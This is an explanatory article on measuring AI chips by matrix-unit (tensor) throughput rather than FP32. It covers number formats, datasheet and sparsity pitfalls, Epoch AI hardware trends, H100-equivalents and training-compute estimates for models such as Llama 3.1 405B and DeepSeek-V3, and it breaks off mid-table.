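# Tensor FLOP/s: measuring AI hardware by matrix-unit throughput instead of FP32

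## How matrix units work and what Tensor FLOP/s counts

Tensor FLOP/s measures the speed of AI hardware as the peak rate at which a chip can do arithmetic on its matrix units, the circuits built for multiplying matrices. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single addition or multiplication, so FLOP measures an amount of work and FLOP/s (FLOP per second) measures a rate. The older measure for the same chips is the FP32 rating, the peak rate of their general-purpose arithmetic units on 32-bit numbers.

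The two measures can differ greatly. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing, lists the NVIDIA A100, a data-centre chip from 2020, in its machine-learning hardware dataset at 1.9 × 10¹³ FLOP/s in FP32 and 3.1 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s in tensor FP16, about 16 times as much. The choice of figure affects the result when someone ranks the A100 against another chip, estimates the computation behind a model from a count of A100s, or checks the chip against a legal limit. Both figures are correct, and both can be calculated by multiplication from the chip's published layout.

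### Number formats

A chip stores a floating-point number in a binary version of scientific notation. One bit holds the sign, the exponent bits set how large or small the number can be, and the mantissa bits hold its digits. A number format fixes how many bits go to each part. *Inside the NVIDIA Ampere Architecture* (Krashinsky and Giroux, 2020) gives the layouts of the longer formats below, and *NVIDIA Tensor Core Evolution* (Patel and Chen, 2025) gives those of the 8-bit formats. The 8-bit formats are named for their layouts, so E4M3 has four exponent bits and three mantissa bits.

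| Format | Total bits | Exponent bits | Mantissa bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 32 | 8 | 23 |
| TF32 | 19 | 8 | 10 |
| FP16 | 16 | 5 | 10 |
| BF16 | 16 | 8 | 7 |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| FP8 (E5M2) | 8 | 5 | 2 |

FP16 and BF16 divide the same 16 bits differently. FP16 cannot represent numbers above 65,504. BF16, developed at Google Brain, covers the full range of FP32 but in coarser steps. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives BF16's relative step size as about 0.008, compared with 0.001 for FP16.

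TF32's name is misleading because the format keeps only 19 bits of each number. It is NVIDIA's format for matrix units, which read ordinary 32-bit data and trim each number before multiplying, so a TF32 rating is a Tensor FLOP/s figure, not an FP32 rating. FP4 has four bits, so it can represent at most sixteen distinct values. INT8 holds only integers, and integer arithmetic is not floating-point, so manufacturers quote INT8 speeds in operations per second (OP/s, or TOPS for trillions).

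### Matrix multiplication in neural networks

Each output of a neural-network layer is a weighted sum of the layer's inputs, usually passed through a simple function. A layer with 1,024 inputs and 1,024 outputs has about a million weights. Each example requires one multiplication and one addition per weight, or about 2.1 million FLOP, while the simple function runs only 1,024 times. When software processes many examples together, it computes all these weighted sums by multiplying a matrix of inputs by a matrix of weights.

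*Data Movement Is All You Need* (Ivanov, Dryden and colleagues, 2020) found that in one layer of BERT, a language model, running on NVIDIA's V100 chip, matrix multiplication made up 99.80% of the FLOP but only 61% of the running time. The other steps do little arithmetic, and their speed is limited by how fast data arrives from memory. A faster matrix unit therefore speeds up almost all of the arithmetic but shortens only part of the running time, which is one reason training runs reach only part of a chip's peak rate.

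### One matrix-unit instruction

A matrix unit takes small blocks of numbers and computes D = A × B + C in a single instruction. On the V100, the first chip with what NVIDIA calls tensor cores, each core works on blocks of four rows and four columns, according to NVIDIA's white paper on the chip. The top-left entry of D is:

d₁₁ = a₁₁b₁₁ + a₁₂b₂₁ + a₁₃b₃₁ + a₁₄b₄₁ + c₁₁

That makes four multiplications and four additions, which engineers count as four multiply-adds of two FLOP each. D has sixteen entries, so the whole block takes 64 multiply-adds, or 128 FLOP, and a V100 tensor core does that many every clock cycle. The chip has 640 tensor cores and runs at up to 1.53 GHz, so its peak throughput is 640 × 64 × 2 × 1.53 billion, or 1.25 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. NVIDIA advertised this as "125 Tensor TFLOPS" (one TFLOPS is a trillion FLOP/s).

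The added term C lets small blocks build up large products. Software cuts the big matrices into tiles, multiplies one pair of tiles, and passes the result back in as C for the next pair. In the sample code of NVIDIA's programming guide to the V100, a group of 32 threads computes one 16 × 16 tile of the output, working through the inputs 16 at a time. With 4,096 inputs, the group would take 256 steps.

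A tensor FLOP is the same addition or multiplication as any other FLOP, performed on a tensor core. A training run that needs 10²¹ FLOP of matrix multiplication needs the same number on tensor cores as on general-purpose cores, but tensor cores finish sooner.

### Why matrix units fit more arithmetic on a chip

Part of the gain comes from issuing fewer instructions. A processor has to fetch and decode every instruction, and for a single addition this takes far more energy than the addition itself. *Domain-Specific Hardware Accelerators* (Dally, Turakhia and Han, 2020) gives the example of an ARM processor that uses over 250 picojoules on an integer-add instruction when the addition alone needs 0.063. GPUs use less energy per instruction, but Patel and Chen still put the overhead of issuing one at about 30 picojoules, compared with 1.5 for the FP16 multiply-add it triggers. A matrix instruction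 incurs that overhead once for hundreds or thousands of multiply-adds.

Krashinsky and Giroux, who were GPU architects at NVIDIA, compared the A100's general-purpose units with its tensor cores on the product of two 16 × 16 blocks, which takes 4,096 multiply-adds. The general-purpose units need 128 instructions and 256 clock cycles, while the tensor cores need two instructions and 16 cycles. Reads and writes of the registers, the small stores beside the arithmetic units, fall from 512 to 28. Some of that last reduction comes from the tensor cores using FP16 inputs, which are shorter than the FP32 inputs used by the general-purpose units.

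Most of the rest of a matrix unit's advantage over general-purpose units comes from reusing the numbers it loads. Multiplying two 4 × 4 blocks takes 64 multiply-adds, each using one number from each block, so the unit loads each of the 32 numbers once and uses it four times. With two 16 × 16 blocks, it uses each number sixteen times. General-purpose units fetch their operands again for every multiply-add.

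Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) reuses data even more. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) describes a grid of 256 × 256 multipliers in which the weights stay in place while the inputs move from cell to cell, so one read from memory feeds a whole line of multipliers. The TPU's designers chose this arrangement, called a systolic array, because reading a large on-chip memory uses much more power than arithmetic does. Control logic takes up just 2% of the TPU's area.

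Shorter numbers also need smaller multipliers. A binary multiplier works much like long multiplication on paper, multiplying every digit of one number by every digit of the other, so its area grows with the square of the number of digits. Wang and Kanwar (2019), in *BFloat16*, estimate that a BF16 multiplier takes up about half the silicon of an FP16 one and an eighth of an FP32 one. WikiChip, an online chip reference, shows the calculation behind this estimate. Counting the leading 1 that the formats don't store, FP32 has 24 significant binary digits, FP16 has 11 and BF16 has 8, and their squares are 576, 121 and 64.

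A whole chip does not speed up in that proportion, because it also has to move the data and add up the results. The A100's tensor cores double their rate each time the inputs take half the space in memory: 156 TFLOPS for TF32, 312 TFLOPS for FP16 and BF16, and 624 TOPS for INT8.

### Mixed precision

The usual tensor FP16 rating is for multiplying 16-bit inputs and adding the products in 32 bits, which engineers call mixed precision. Each FP16 input has at most 11 significant binary digits, so the product of two has at most 22. FP32 can hold that exactly, so the multiplication adds no rounding error.

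Keeping the running total in 32 bits matters more as the total grows. The next number FP16 can represent after 2,048 is 2,050, so adding 0.5 to an FP16 total of 2,048 a thousand times leaves it unchanged, while a 32-bit total would rise by 500.

Whether a network can learn from inputs this coarse is an empirical question. Narang, Diamos and colleagues (2017), in *Mixed Precision Training*, trained networks for vision, speech and language both in FP32 and in mixed precision. On six image classifiers the accuracies differed by less than 0.3 percentage points, and mixed precision came out ahead on five of them. The method needed two safeguards besides the 32-bit sums:

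- **A 32-bit master copy of the weights.** Training changes each weight by tiny steps, and in FP16 a step smaller than about 1/2,048 of the weight can round away to nothing. When the researchers updated 16-bit weights directly, a Mandarin speech model lost 80% of its accuracy relative to the FP32 version.
- **Loss scaling.** The gradients, which tell the training procedure how to adjust each weight, are often too small for FP16 and turn into zeros. Multiplying the loss (the measure of error) by a constant enlarges every gradient by the same factor, and the software divides the factor out again before the update. One object detector failed to train without scaling and matched its FP32 accuracy with a factor of 8.

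Networks tolerate rough multiplications largely because the sums and the slow build-up of updates, where small errors would do lasting damage, stay in 32 bits. Wang and Kanwar report that, in Google's experience, networks are far more sensitive to the size of the exponent than to the size of the mantissa. This favours BF16, which has the range of FP32 and so needs no loss scaling. BF16 still needs a 32-bit master copy of the weights in most cases. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that BF16 resolves steps of only about 0.8%, and treats 32-bit master weights as essential for reinforcement learning and most important in long runs.

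Formats shorter than 16 bits leave less margin for numerical error, so success at 16 bits does not guarantee success below it. NVIDIA's Hopper chips introduced FP8 with sums nominally in FP32, but Patel and Chen report that the tensor cores kept only 13 mantissa bits of each sum, and that software had to move partial sums to the general-purpose cores at intervals to protect accuracy. Researchers have since trained models in NVIDIA's four-bit NVFP4 format, the subject of *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025). *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (2026) compares recipes for the format on medium-scale language models and leaves open whether its conclusions apply to larger production runs.

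### Deriving the A100's two ratings

NVIDIA (2020), in *NVIDIA Ampere Architecture In-Depth*, gives the parts list. The A100 has 432 tensor cores, each able to do 256 FP16 multiply-adds per clock cycle, and 6,912 general-purpose FP32 cores, each able to do one. The top clock speed is 1.41 GHz. With two FLOP to a multiply-add:

- Tensor FP16: 432 × 256 × 2 × 1.41 × 10⁹ = 3.12 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s
- FP32: 6,912 × 1 × 2 × 1.41 × 10⁹ = 1.95 × 10¹³ FLOP/s

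These are the two numbers in Epoch AI's dataset, give or take rounding. Both are ceilings, since they assume that every core completes its full quota in every cycle. The ratio is exactly 16 because the chip has sixteen FP32 cores for each tensor core, and in one cycle those sixteen do 16 multiply-adds while the tensor core does 256. (NVIDIA also prints a doubled "sparse" figure, for matrices in which half the entries are zero in a set pattern.)

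How much of the 16 comes from shorter numbers, and how much from the matrix unit? The A100's general-purpose units can also work in 16 bits, so NVIDIA's own ratings allow a comparison, here in TFLOPS:

| Format | General-purpose units | Tensor cores | Gain from tensor cores |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP64 | 9.7 | 19.5 | 2× |
| FP32 | 19.5 | none | |
| TF32 | none | 156 | |
| BF16 | 39 | 312 | 8× |
| FP16 | 78 | 312 | 4× |

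With FP16, the shorter format raises throughput by a factor of four (19.5 to 78 TFLOP/s) and the matrix unit raises it by another factor of four (78 to 312). With BF16, the factors are two and eight. The total is 16 either way, but there is no single right way to divide it between the format and the matrix unit, because the split depends on how much 16-bit capacity NVIDIA chose to build into the general-purpose units.

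Double precision (FP64) offers the cleanest test because the ordinary and matrix units work on numbers of the same length, and the matrix unit doubles throughput. The FP16 comparison slightly understates the tensor cores' advantage, because they keep 32-bit sums while an ordinary FP16 multiply-add returns 16 bits. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) estimates a roughly tenfold gain from FP32 to tensor FP16 across chips, and also says that not all of it should be credited to the shorter format.

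### Origins

Google built the first TPU after projecting in 2013 that three minutes of voice search per user per day would force it to double its data centres. Jouppi and colleagues report that the chip took 15 months from design to deployment in 2015. Its 65,536 multipliers ran at 700 MHz, which gives 92 trillion operations per second. They multiplied 8-bit integers, so the chip had no FLOP/s rating. Google used it only to run trained models and bought GPUs for training. The second and third generations multiplied BF16 numbers and added the results in 32-bit precision, and they could also train models.

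NVIDIA followed with the V100 in 2017. According to Patel and Chen, the company added the tensor cores only a few months before the design went to manufacturing. AMD calls its matrix units Matrix Cores, and Google uses the name "matrix multiplication unit". "Tensor" is the general mathematical word for an array of numbers. Its use in the measure's name comes largely from NVIDIA, whose A100 datasheet has the phrase "Tensor floating-point operations per second". For an AMD or Google chip, Tensor FLOP/s means the peak rate of the chip's matrix units in a stated number format.

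## Choosing the right rating for a chip and comparing chips over time

NVIDIA lists eight peak rates for the H100 SXM, the version of its H100 chip that mounts directly on a server board. They range from 34 to 3,958 trillion operations per second. To choose the rate that applies to a training run, a reader needs to know which unit does the arithmetic, which number format it uses, whether the rating assumes sparse matrices, and which version of the chip is in the server.

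### Reading a datasheet

NVIDIA labels its matrix-unit rates "Tensor Core". A row marked only "FP32" gives the rate of the general-purpose units, which is 67 TFLOPS on the H100 SXM. Training is mostly matrix multiplication, so a tensor row is the right one for almost any recent model. The FP32 row suits older models because developers typically trained in FP32 before 2019, according to Epoch AI's guidance on estimating training compute.

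The right rating is the one for the number format the developer trained in. The tensor ratings of the A100 and H100 double with each shorter format, so guessing wrong by one step makes the rating wrong by a factor of two.

Sparsity accounts for another factor of two. Since the A100, NVIDIA's tensor cores have been able to skip multiplications when two of every four neighbouring entries in a matrix are zero. This halves the computation time, and NVIDIA counts the skipped multiplications as if the chip had performed them. Ordinary training uses matrices without this pattern, so the dense rating applies. NVIDIA prints the sparse figures for the H100 and marks them with an asterisk. According to the footnote in Manuals.plus' copy of the PCIe version's datasheet, *NVIDIA H100 Tensor Core GPU*, the ratings are half as high without sparsity.

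Halving the starred figures gives the H100 SXM dense ratings of 495 TFLOPS in TF32, 990 in FP16 and BF16, and 1,979 in FP8. The same number can therefore refer to different ratings. NVIDIA's sparse TF32 rating of 989 matches the dense FP16 rating apart from rounding, and 1,979 is both the sparse FP16 rating and the dense FP8 rating.

The chip's full name matters because NVIDIA sells the H100 in several versions. The PCIe card, which plugs into a standard expansion slot, is slower than the SXM version and draws at most 350 watts, compared with 700 for the SXM. NVIDIA rates the PCIe card at 51 TFLOPS in FP32 and 1,513 in sparse FP16.

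Suppose a developer trained a model in BF16 on H100 SXM chips. The right rating is 990 TFLOP/s, which compares as follows with the wrong ratings people are likely to use:

| Rating used by mistake | TFLOP/s | Error |
|---|---|---|
| FP32 on general-purpose units | 67 | about 15 times too low |
| TF32, dense | 495 | half the right figure |
| FP16, sparse | 1,979 | double the right figure |
| FP16, dense, H100 NVL | 836 | 16% too low |
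| FP16, dense, H100 PCIe | 757 | 24% too low |

Old datasheets and copies also contain errors. NVIDIA (2023) listed the H100 NVL at 134 TFLOPS in FP32 and 3,958 in sparse FP16, but the company's current page lists 60 and 1,671. The older figures are exactly twice those of the SXM. NVIDIA marketed the NVL as two cards joined by a bridge, so the older sheet probably rated the pair. NVIDIA (2024), in a datasheet on the website of the system builder Microway, gives the SXM rounder figures of 60 and 2,000. The Manuals.plus copy lists 51 TFLOPS for TF32 on the PCIe card, which is the FP32 figure repeated by mistake. The TF32 rating should be half of the 1,513 listed for FP16.

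### Tensor and non-tensor fields in Epoch AI's database

Many analysts take chip ratings from Epoch AI's hardware database instead of datasheets. Epoch AI defines its FP64, FP32 and FP16 fields as non-tensor performance, and its TF32 and Tensor-FP16/BF16 fields as tensor performance. The integer fields have no tensor label, but the A100's INT8 entry of 6.2 × 10¹⁴ is its tensor-core rate.

The "ML OP/s" field gives a chip's highest rate in any format of eight bits or more. For the A100, that is 624 trillion operations per second in INT8, twice its tensor-FP16 rate and 32 times its FP32 rate. The highest rate can be in different formats on different chips, so comparing chips by this field can mix formats. The V100 has no INT8 tensor mode, so its highest rate is 125 trillion operations per second in tensor FP16. The A100's ML OP/s figure is about five times the V100's, but its tensor-FP16 rate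 is only 2.5 times as high.

The FP16 field, which is supposed to hold non-tensor ratings, also needs checking. In Epoch AI's published table, at least eight chips, including NVIDIA's B200 and AMD's MI300X, have the same matrix-unit rating in both the FP16 and Tensor-FP16 columns. The H100 SXM has separate values, 1.3 × 10¹⁴ for FP16 and 9.9 × 10¹⁴ for Tensor-FP16. Comparing it with the B200 therefore shows a 17-fold gain in the FP16 column but only a 2.2-fold gain in the Tensor-FP16 column.

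### The 2023 study

Epoch AI first separated tensor ratings from FP32 ratings in its November 2023 study of hardware trends. The study covered 47 accelerators commonly used in machine-learning experiments since 2010 and 1,948 general GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. Among the 45 machine-learning chips used for the FP32 estimate, performance doubled every 2.3 years (interval 2.1 to 2.6 years). General GPUs improved at nearly the same rate from a lower level.

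The researchers then divided each chip's rating in the newer formats by its FP32 rating. The H100's ratios were far higher than the average chip's.

| Format | Average gain over FP32 | H100 gain over FP32 |
|---|---|---|
| TF32 | about 5× | about 7× |
| Tensor FP16 | about 8× | about 15× |
| INT8 | about 13× | about 30× |

FP32 performance doubles every 2.3 years, so an eightfold gain, or three doublings, would take about seven years. A forecaster who tracks only FP32 therefore misses about seven years of progress when developers move to tensor FP16. Epoch AI estimates that the lower-precision formats are equivalent to three to nine years of FP32 progress. The low end looks too low, because even a fivefold gain would take 5.3 years at the FP32 rate.

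The averages are rough because the dataset had only seven chips with a TF32 rating, eight with tensor FP16 and ten with INT8. The researchers did not estimate a growth rate for any of these formats. They left out chips that ran no faster in the shorter format, so the averages describe hardware with dedicated support and would overstate the gain for a chip picked at random. The tenfold gain for tensor FP16 comes from the study's summary, but its analysis gives an eightfold gain, which the researchers call "very speculative" in the conclusion. A chip's own ratings in the two formats are a better guide to its gain than either number.

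### Rankings that reverse

If every chip gained the same amount from its matrix units, FP32 would still put chips in the right order. The gains differ too much for that. These are the dense ratings in Epoch AI's current data, in TFLOP/s:

| Chip | FP32 | Tensor FP16 | Tensor FP16 ÷ FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA L40 | 91 | 180 | 2 |
| NVIDIA H100 SXM | 67 | 990 | 15 |
| NVIDIA H20 | 44 | 150 | 3 |
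| Intel Gaudi 3 | 14 | 1,700 | about 120 |

The L40 had the highest FP32 rating in the 2023 study and the most general-purpose cores of any chip in the dataset. Its FP32 rating is 36% higher than the H100's, but its tensor FP16 rating is less than a fifth of the H100's. Gaudi 3 ranks last in FP32 and first in tensor FP16 because Intel devoted nearly all of the chip's arithmetic capacity to matrix units. The H20, which NVIDIA designed for sale in China, has two-thirds of the H100's FP32 rating but only 15% of its tensor rating.

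Rankings by performance per dollar can reverse in the same way. In the 2023 study, AMD's Radeon RX 7900 XTX, a gaming card, offered the most FP32 arithmetic per dollar of any chip. Epoch AI found that NVIDIA's RTX 4090 delivered about ten times as many operations per dollar in INT4, thanks to its tensor cores. The study overstates INT4's use in training by calling it common, since Epoch AI's later work on number formats treats four-bit training as still to come. The gap is much smaller in 16-bit arithmetic, where the current data list the RTX 4090 at 330 TFLOP/s and the Radeon at 120, less than a threefold difference before accounting for price.

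The H20 is a better example for data centres. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 it offered 0.32 times as much low-precision performance per dollar as the H100. Since the H20 has 15% of the H100's low-precision performance, its price must have been a little under half the H100's. The H20 has 66% of the H100's FP32 rating, so by that measure it would appear to offer about 1.4 times as much performance per dollar.

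### Why researchers still use FP32

The FP32 record is longer and more complete than the tensor record. Epoch AI's FP32 entries go back to 2008, nine years before its first tensor-FP16 entry. The 2023 study had 45 chips with an FP32 rating but only eight with a tensor-FP16 rating. A trend line needs many chips over many years, and every general-purpose GPU has an FP32 rating.

Epoch AI used FP32 in an earlier study of 470 GPUs released from 2006 to 2021 because that format had the most data and its trend did not differ statistically significantly from FP16's. FP32 performance per dollar doubled every 2.46 years, while FP16 performance per dollar doubled every 2.3 years among the 91 GPUs with both a price and an FP16 rating. However, the interval for FP16 ran from 1.7 to 3.6 years, so the data could not rule out a substantial difference. Epoch AI also dropped the FP16 figures for 20 GPUs because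 they were about 60 times lower than the FP32 figures and looked like errors.

In 2019, Asya Bergal found that performance per dollar doubled every 4.4 years in FP32 but every 1.8 years in FP16 with fused multiply-adds, the operation that tensor cores perform in bulk. Epoch AI suspected the difference came from her method, which followed only the best chip at each date and left nine data points. Her result was weak evidence for an exact rate, but the tensor ratings published since then show the two measures diverging.

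A LessWrong reader asked Epoch AI for price-performance figures in BF16. Epoch replied that FP32 had more data and was easier to study, and promised to analyze other formats, which the 2023 study covered. Epoch's staff also warned against simply multiplying the FP32 figures by 15, because developers often choose chips for raw speed and fast connections over low cost.

FP32 is still a reasonable way to compare GPUs over their long history, especially before 2017, but it is a misleading measure of recent chips' capacity for AI.

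### The picture in 2026

By November 2026, Epoch AI's database covered more than 180 accelerators. In this larger set, Epoch AI finds that 16-bit performance has grown by 36% a year, doubling every 2.3 years, and that 32-bit performance has followed a similar trend. The FP16 column includes matrix-unit ratings for some recent chips, so the 36% may reflect part of the jump to tensor cores as well as the underlying improvement.

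Average gains over FP32 are now about 6 times for TF32, 11 times for tensor FP16 and 13 times for INT8. According to Epoch AI, these formats and the tensor cores that run them account for about half of the overall performance improvement since the formats appeared. The same page lists the H100's gain from FP32 to INT8 as 59 times, although the ratings in its table give 30. The larger number matches NVIDIA's sparse INT8 rating of 3,958 divided by the FP32 rating of 67, so even specialists can mix up dense and sparse figures.

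NVIDIA's main data-centre chips show how far the two measures have separated. The ratings are dense and in TFLOP/s.

| Chip | Release | FP32 | Tensor FP16 | Tensor FP16 ÷ FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 2017 | 16 | 125 | 8 |
| A100 | 2020 | 19.5 | 312 | 16 |
| H100 SXM | 2022 | 67 | 990 | 15 |
| H200 SXM | 2024 | 67 | 990 | 15 |
| Blackwell Ultra | 2025 | 80 | 2,500 | 31 |

From the H200 to Blackwell Ultra, the FP32 rating rose by 19% and the tensor-FP16 rating by about 150%. Over the eight years from the V100 to Blackwell Ultra, FP32 rose fivefold, doubling every 3.5 years, while tensor FP16 rose twentyfold, doubling every 1.9 years. These rates are based on two chips from one company, but they show that the gains from matrix units continued after the initial jump in 2017.

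No single format gives an unbroken series, though. Blackwell Ultra's INT8 rating is 1.6 × 10¹⁴, less than a tenth of the H200's, so an INT8 trend line would make NVIDIA's newer chip look much slower overall.

The most relevant format depends on what developers use. Epoch AI's *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* (2025) searched the papers and code of 837 notable models and identified the training format of 272. FP16 and BF16 were each used in half of models by about their third year and became the default within five. If FP8 follows the same path, it will be the standard by around 2028, with four-bit training possibly after that. The largest developers publish few training details, so the sample may not reflect their practices. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database updated in November 2026, says 8-bit formats are already widespread in training at major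 laboratories, but it presents this as Epoch AI's understanding, not a count. For a recent model with no published format, BF16 and FP8 are both plausible, and the choice changes the rating by a factor of two.

Moving to a shorter format speeds up training by less than the ratings suggest. NVIDIA's *Using NVFP4 Low-Precision Model Training for Higher Throughput Without Losing Accuracy* reports 1,165 TFLOP/s per chip in BF16, 1,547 in FP8 and 1,850 in the four-bit format NVFP4 when training the language model Llama 3 8B on GB200 chips. FP8 was 1.33 times as fast as BF16, although the chip's 8-bit peak is twice its 16-bit peak. The four-bit run, which kept the last four layers in BF16, was 1.59 times as fast as the BF16 run.

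Epoch AI has also moved its price-performance figures away from FP32. It now multiplies each chip's peak rate by the bit length of the format, as the US export-control score does, and divides the result by price. On this measure, the average dollar spent on AI chips bought 49% more performance each year from 2023 to 2025, a doubling every 1.7 years. Performance per dollar grew 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to NVIDIA's Blackwell chips. The doubling time is shorter than in the 470-GPU study, but this does not show that progress has sped up since then, because the new series also weights chips by spending and covers only twelve quarters.

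In late 2025, Google's TPU v6e offered 5.9 times as many tensor FLOP/s per dollar as an NVIDIA H100, and Amazon's Trainium2 offered 4.4 times as many. These ratios use the prices Google and Amazon pay their manufacturing partners, while the H100 price includes NVIDIA's profit, so an outside customer would see a smaller advantage.

### H100-equivalents

Companies and countries own mixtures of chips, so researchers often convert the totals into H100-equivalents. Epoch AI divides a chip's peak rate for dense 8-bit operations, either FP8 or INT8, by the H100's rate, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 does about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. An A100 counts as 0.32, because its peak is 624 trillion operations per second and the H100's is 1,979 trillion.

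Converting chips to H100-equivalents captures growth that a chip count would miss. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom, which supplies TPUs to Google, shipped roughly 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, about 65% more than in the previous quarter. Their combined computing power doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents because the mix also shifted to more powerful chips.

Epoch AI chose 8-bit formats because they are widely used, and argues that the choice seldom matters because most chips double their rate when the format halves in length. The A100, for example, counts as 0.32 of an H100 by either its 8-bit or its FP16 rating. Converting by FP32 ratings would give very different results for some chips. A thousand L40s would count as about 1,360 H100s in FP32 but only about 180 in 8-bit operations.

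Some accelerators run no faster in 8 bits than in 16, so the choice of format changes how they compare with chips that do. The Frontier supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory has 37,632 AMD MI250X accelerators with a combined peak of 1.44 × 10¹⁹ operations per second in either format. Epoch AI's database of GPU clusters lists Frontier at 7,283 H100-equivalents, which is that peak divided by the H100's FP8 rating. Dividing by the H100's dense FP16 rating would give about 14,600.

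The cluster database uses a slightly different rule from the sales database. It takes the highest non-sparse rate among a chip's 32-, 16- and 8-bit formats, according to Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters Documentation* (2025). A chip with no 8-bit mode therefore has its 16-bit rate compared with the H100's 8-bit rate, which halves its score relative to a 16-bit comparison. Epoch AI cautions that H100-equivalents are not "a well defined measurement" and work less well for supercomputers built before about 2021. Published totals are comparable only if they use the same format and rule.

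## Estimating the compute of a training run from its hardware

Anyone who knows which chips a developer used, and for how long, can estimate a model's training compute by multiplying four numbers:

training compute = number of chips × seconds × peak Tensor FLOP/s × utilization

The peak is the chip's dense rating, and utilization is the share of it that the run achieved. For example, 1,000 H100 SXM chips running for 30 days at 40% of their BF16 rating perform about 1.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers often combine the number of chips and the training time into chip-hours. Epoch AI's *Epoch Database Guide* recommends this formula as one of two ways to estimate a total that the developer did not publish.

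### Checking the estimate against the model's size

The other way needs no information about hardware:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Parameters are mostly the model's weights, and a token is a word or piece of a word. The 6 is 2 × 3, because a matrix multiplication takes 2 FLOP per weight for each token, and training needs three multiplications of that size in every layer. The first computes the layer's output. The second computes how the error depends on the layer's inputs, which is needed to do the same for the layer before it. The third computes how the error depends on the weights, which is needed to adjust them. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, calls these steps Fprop, Dgrad and Wgrad.

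The formula counts only active parameters because many recent models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through a few of their many sub-networks. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for any one token, so using the total would overstate its compute 18-fold. *ÜberWeb* (2026), a study of multilingual training data, also uses active parameters in the formula, which it calls the standard approximation.

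The approximation leaves out part of attention, the step in which a model compares each token with others in the same text. That work grows with the length of the text. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) uses a longer formula that includes it:

FLOP per token = 6 × (parameters − embedding parameters) + 12 × layers × attention width × text length

Embedding parameters are a lookup table that turns tokens into numbers, so they need no multiplication. For a model with about 7.5 billion non-embedding parameters and texts of 8,192 tokens, the attention term makes up 22% of the total. It would add only about 8% to the estimate for Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest model of 2024, because that model's weights account for far more of the computation.

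### Llama 3.1 405B and the wrong rating

Meta trained Llama 3 405B on 15.6 trillion tokens, and the model uses all 405 billion parameters on every token. Counting 6 FLOP per parameter per token gives 6 × 405 × 10⁹ × 15.6 × 10¹², or 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which matches the total in Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The run used up to 16,384 H100s. Each achieved 380 to 430 TFLOP/s, depending on the stage of training, and Meta reports this as 38% to 43% of the BF16 peak.

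At 400 TFLOP/s per chip, 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 26 million H100-hours. Meta also reports that more than 90% of elapsed time went to useful training, so the whole run would have taken up to 29 million H100-hours. Utilization was about 36% over all those hours and roughly 41% while the chips were training. An estimate that applies the higher utilization to total chip-hours will overstate the compute.

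Using the FP32 rating causes a much larger error. At 67 TFLOP/s, 29 million H100-hours yield at most 7.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, even with no idle time. That is below the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold at which EU law presumes that a model carries systemic risk, while the true total is nearly four times the threshold. The mistake is visible in the size check, because reaching 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP would require a utilization of over 500%.

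### DeepSeek-V3 and the choice of peak

DeepSeek-V3's compute is harder to estimate from its hardware because DeepSeek trained it mostly in FP8. Its 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens give 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. DeepSeek reports 2.664 million H800 chip-hours for pre-training. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), the company's follow-up paper, describes the H800 as similar to the H100 but with weaker FP64 performance and slower links between chips, so the H100's tensor ratings apply.

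| Rating | TFLOP/s | FLOP at peak over the run | Implied utilization |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16, dense | 989 | 9.5 × 10²⁴ | 35% |
| FP8, dense | 1,979 | 1.9 × 10²⁵ | 17% |
| FP32 | 67 | 6.4 × 10²³ | 510% |

The FP32 row is impossible. The run's true ceiling was between those in the other two rows, because DeepSeek kept attention, the output layer and some smaller components in BF16 or FP32.

A published utilization figure should be multiplied only by the peak throughput used to calculate it. DeepSeek reports 38.9% utilization, measured against the BF16 peak. An analyst who knows that the model was trained in FP8 might multiply 38.9% by the FP8 peak instead, which would double the estimate. *Format-Aware Fusion* also uses the BF16 peak to report utilization for four-bit training, and notes that the result describes effective training speed rather than how busy the four-bit circuits were.

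DeepSeek's 38.9% is higher than the 35% in the table because it includes attention, which the estimate of 6 × 37 billion FLOP per token omits. DeepSeek trained on 272.8 billion tokens a day with 2,048 chips, so its reported speed works out at 2.5 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, compared with 2.2 × 10¹¹ from the estimate. For attention, the 38.9% counts only comparisons between a token and earlier ones, which make up half of the full attention grid. With the full grid, DeepSeek reports 43.7%, or 2.8 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token. Half the grid therefore takes about 0.3 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, which matches the difference between DeepSeek's 2.5 × 10¹¹ and the estimate.

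Downtime does not seem to be a factor. The 2.664 million hours are exactly 14.8 times DeepSeek's figure of 180,000 hours per trillion tokens, so the company may have calculated the total from training speed. The total would then exclude any time the cluster stood idle.

### Beam, a run from 2026

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives unusually complete figures for the first open model from Reflection, an American AI company. Reflection trained Beam on 6,144 NVIDIA GB300 chips for 21.9 days, mainly in BF16, and assumes a peak of 2,250 TFLOP/s per chip. At that peak, the chips would have performed 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Beam has 23.4 billion active parameters and was trained on 23.8 trillion tokens, so the size check gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

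According to the report, the chips ran at 21% of peak in steady operation and averaged 18% over all training steps, including the slow periods after restarts. Only 77% of the elapsed time went to steps that Reflection kept in the final model. Engineers call this share goodput.

| Utilization used | Estimate (FLOP) | Compared with the size check |
|---|---|---|
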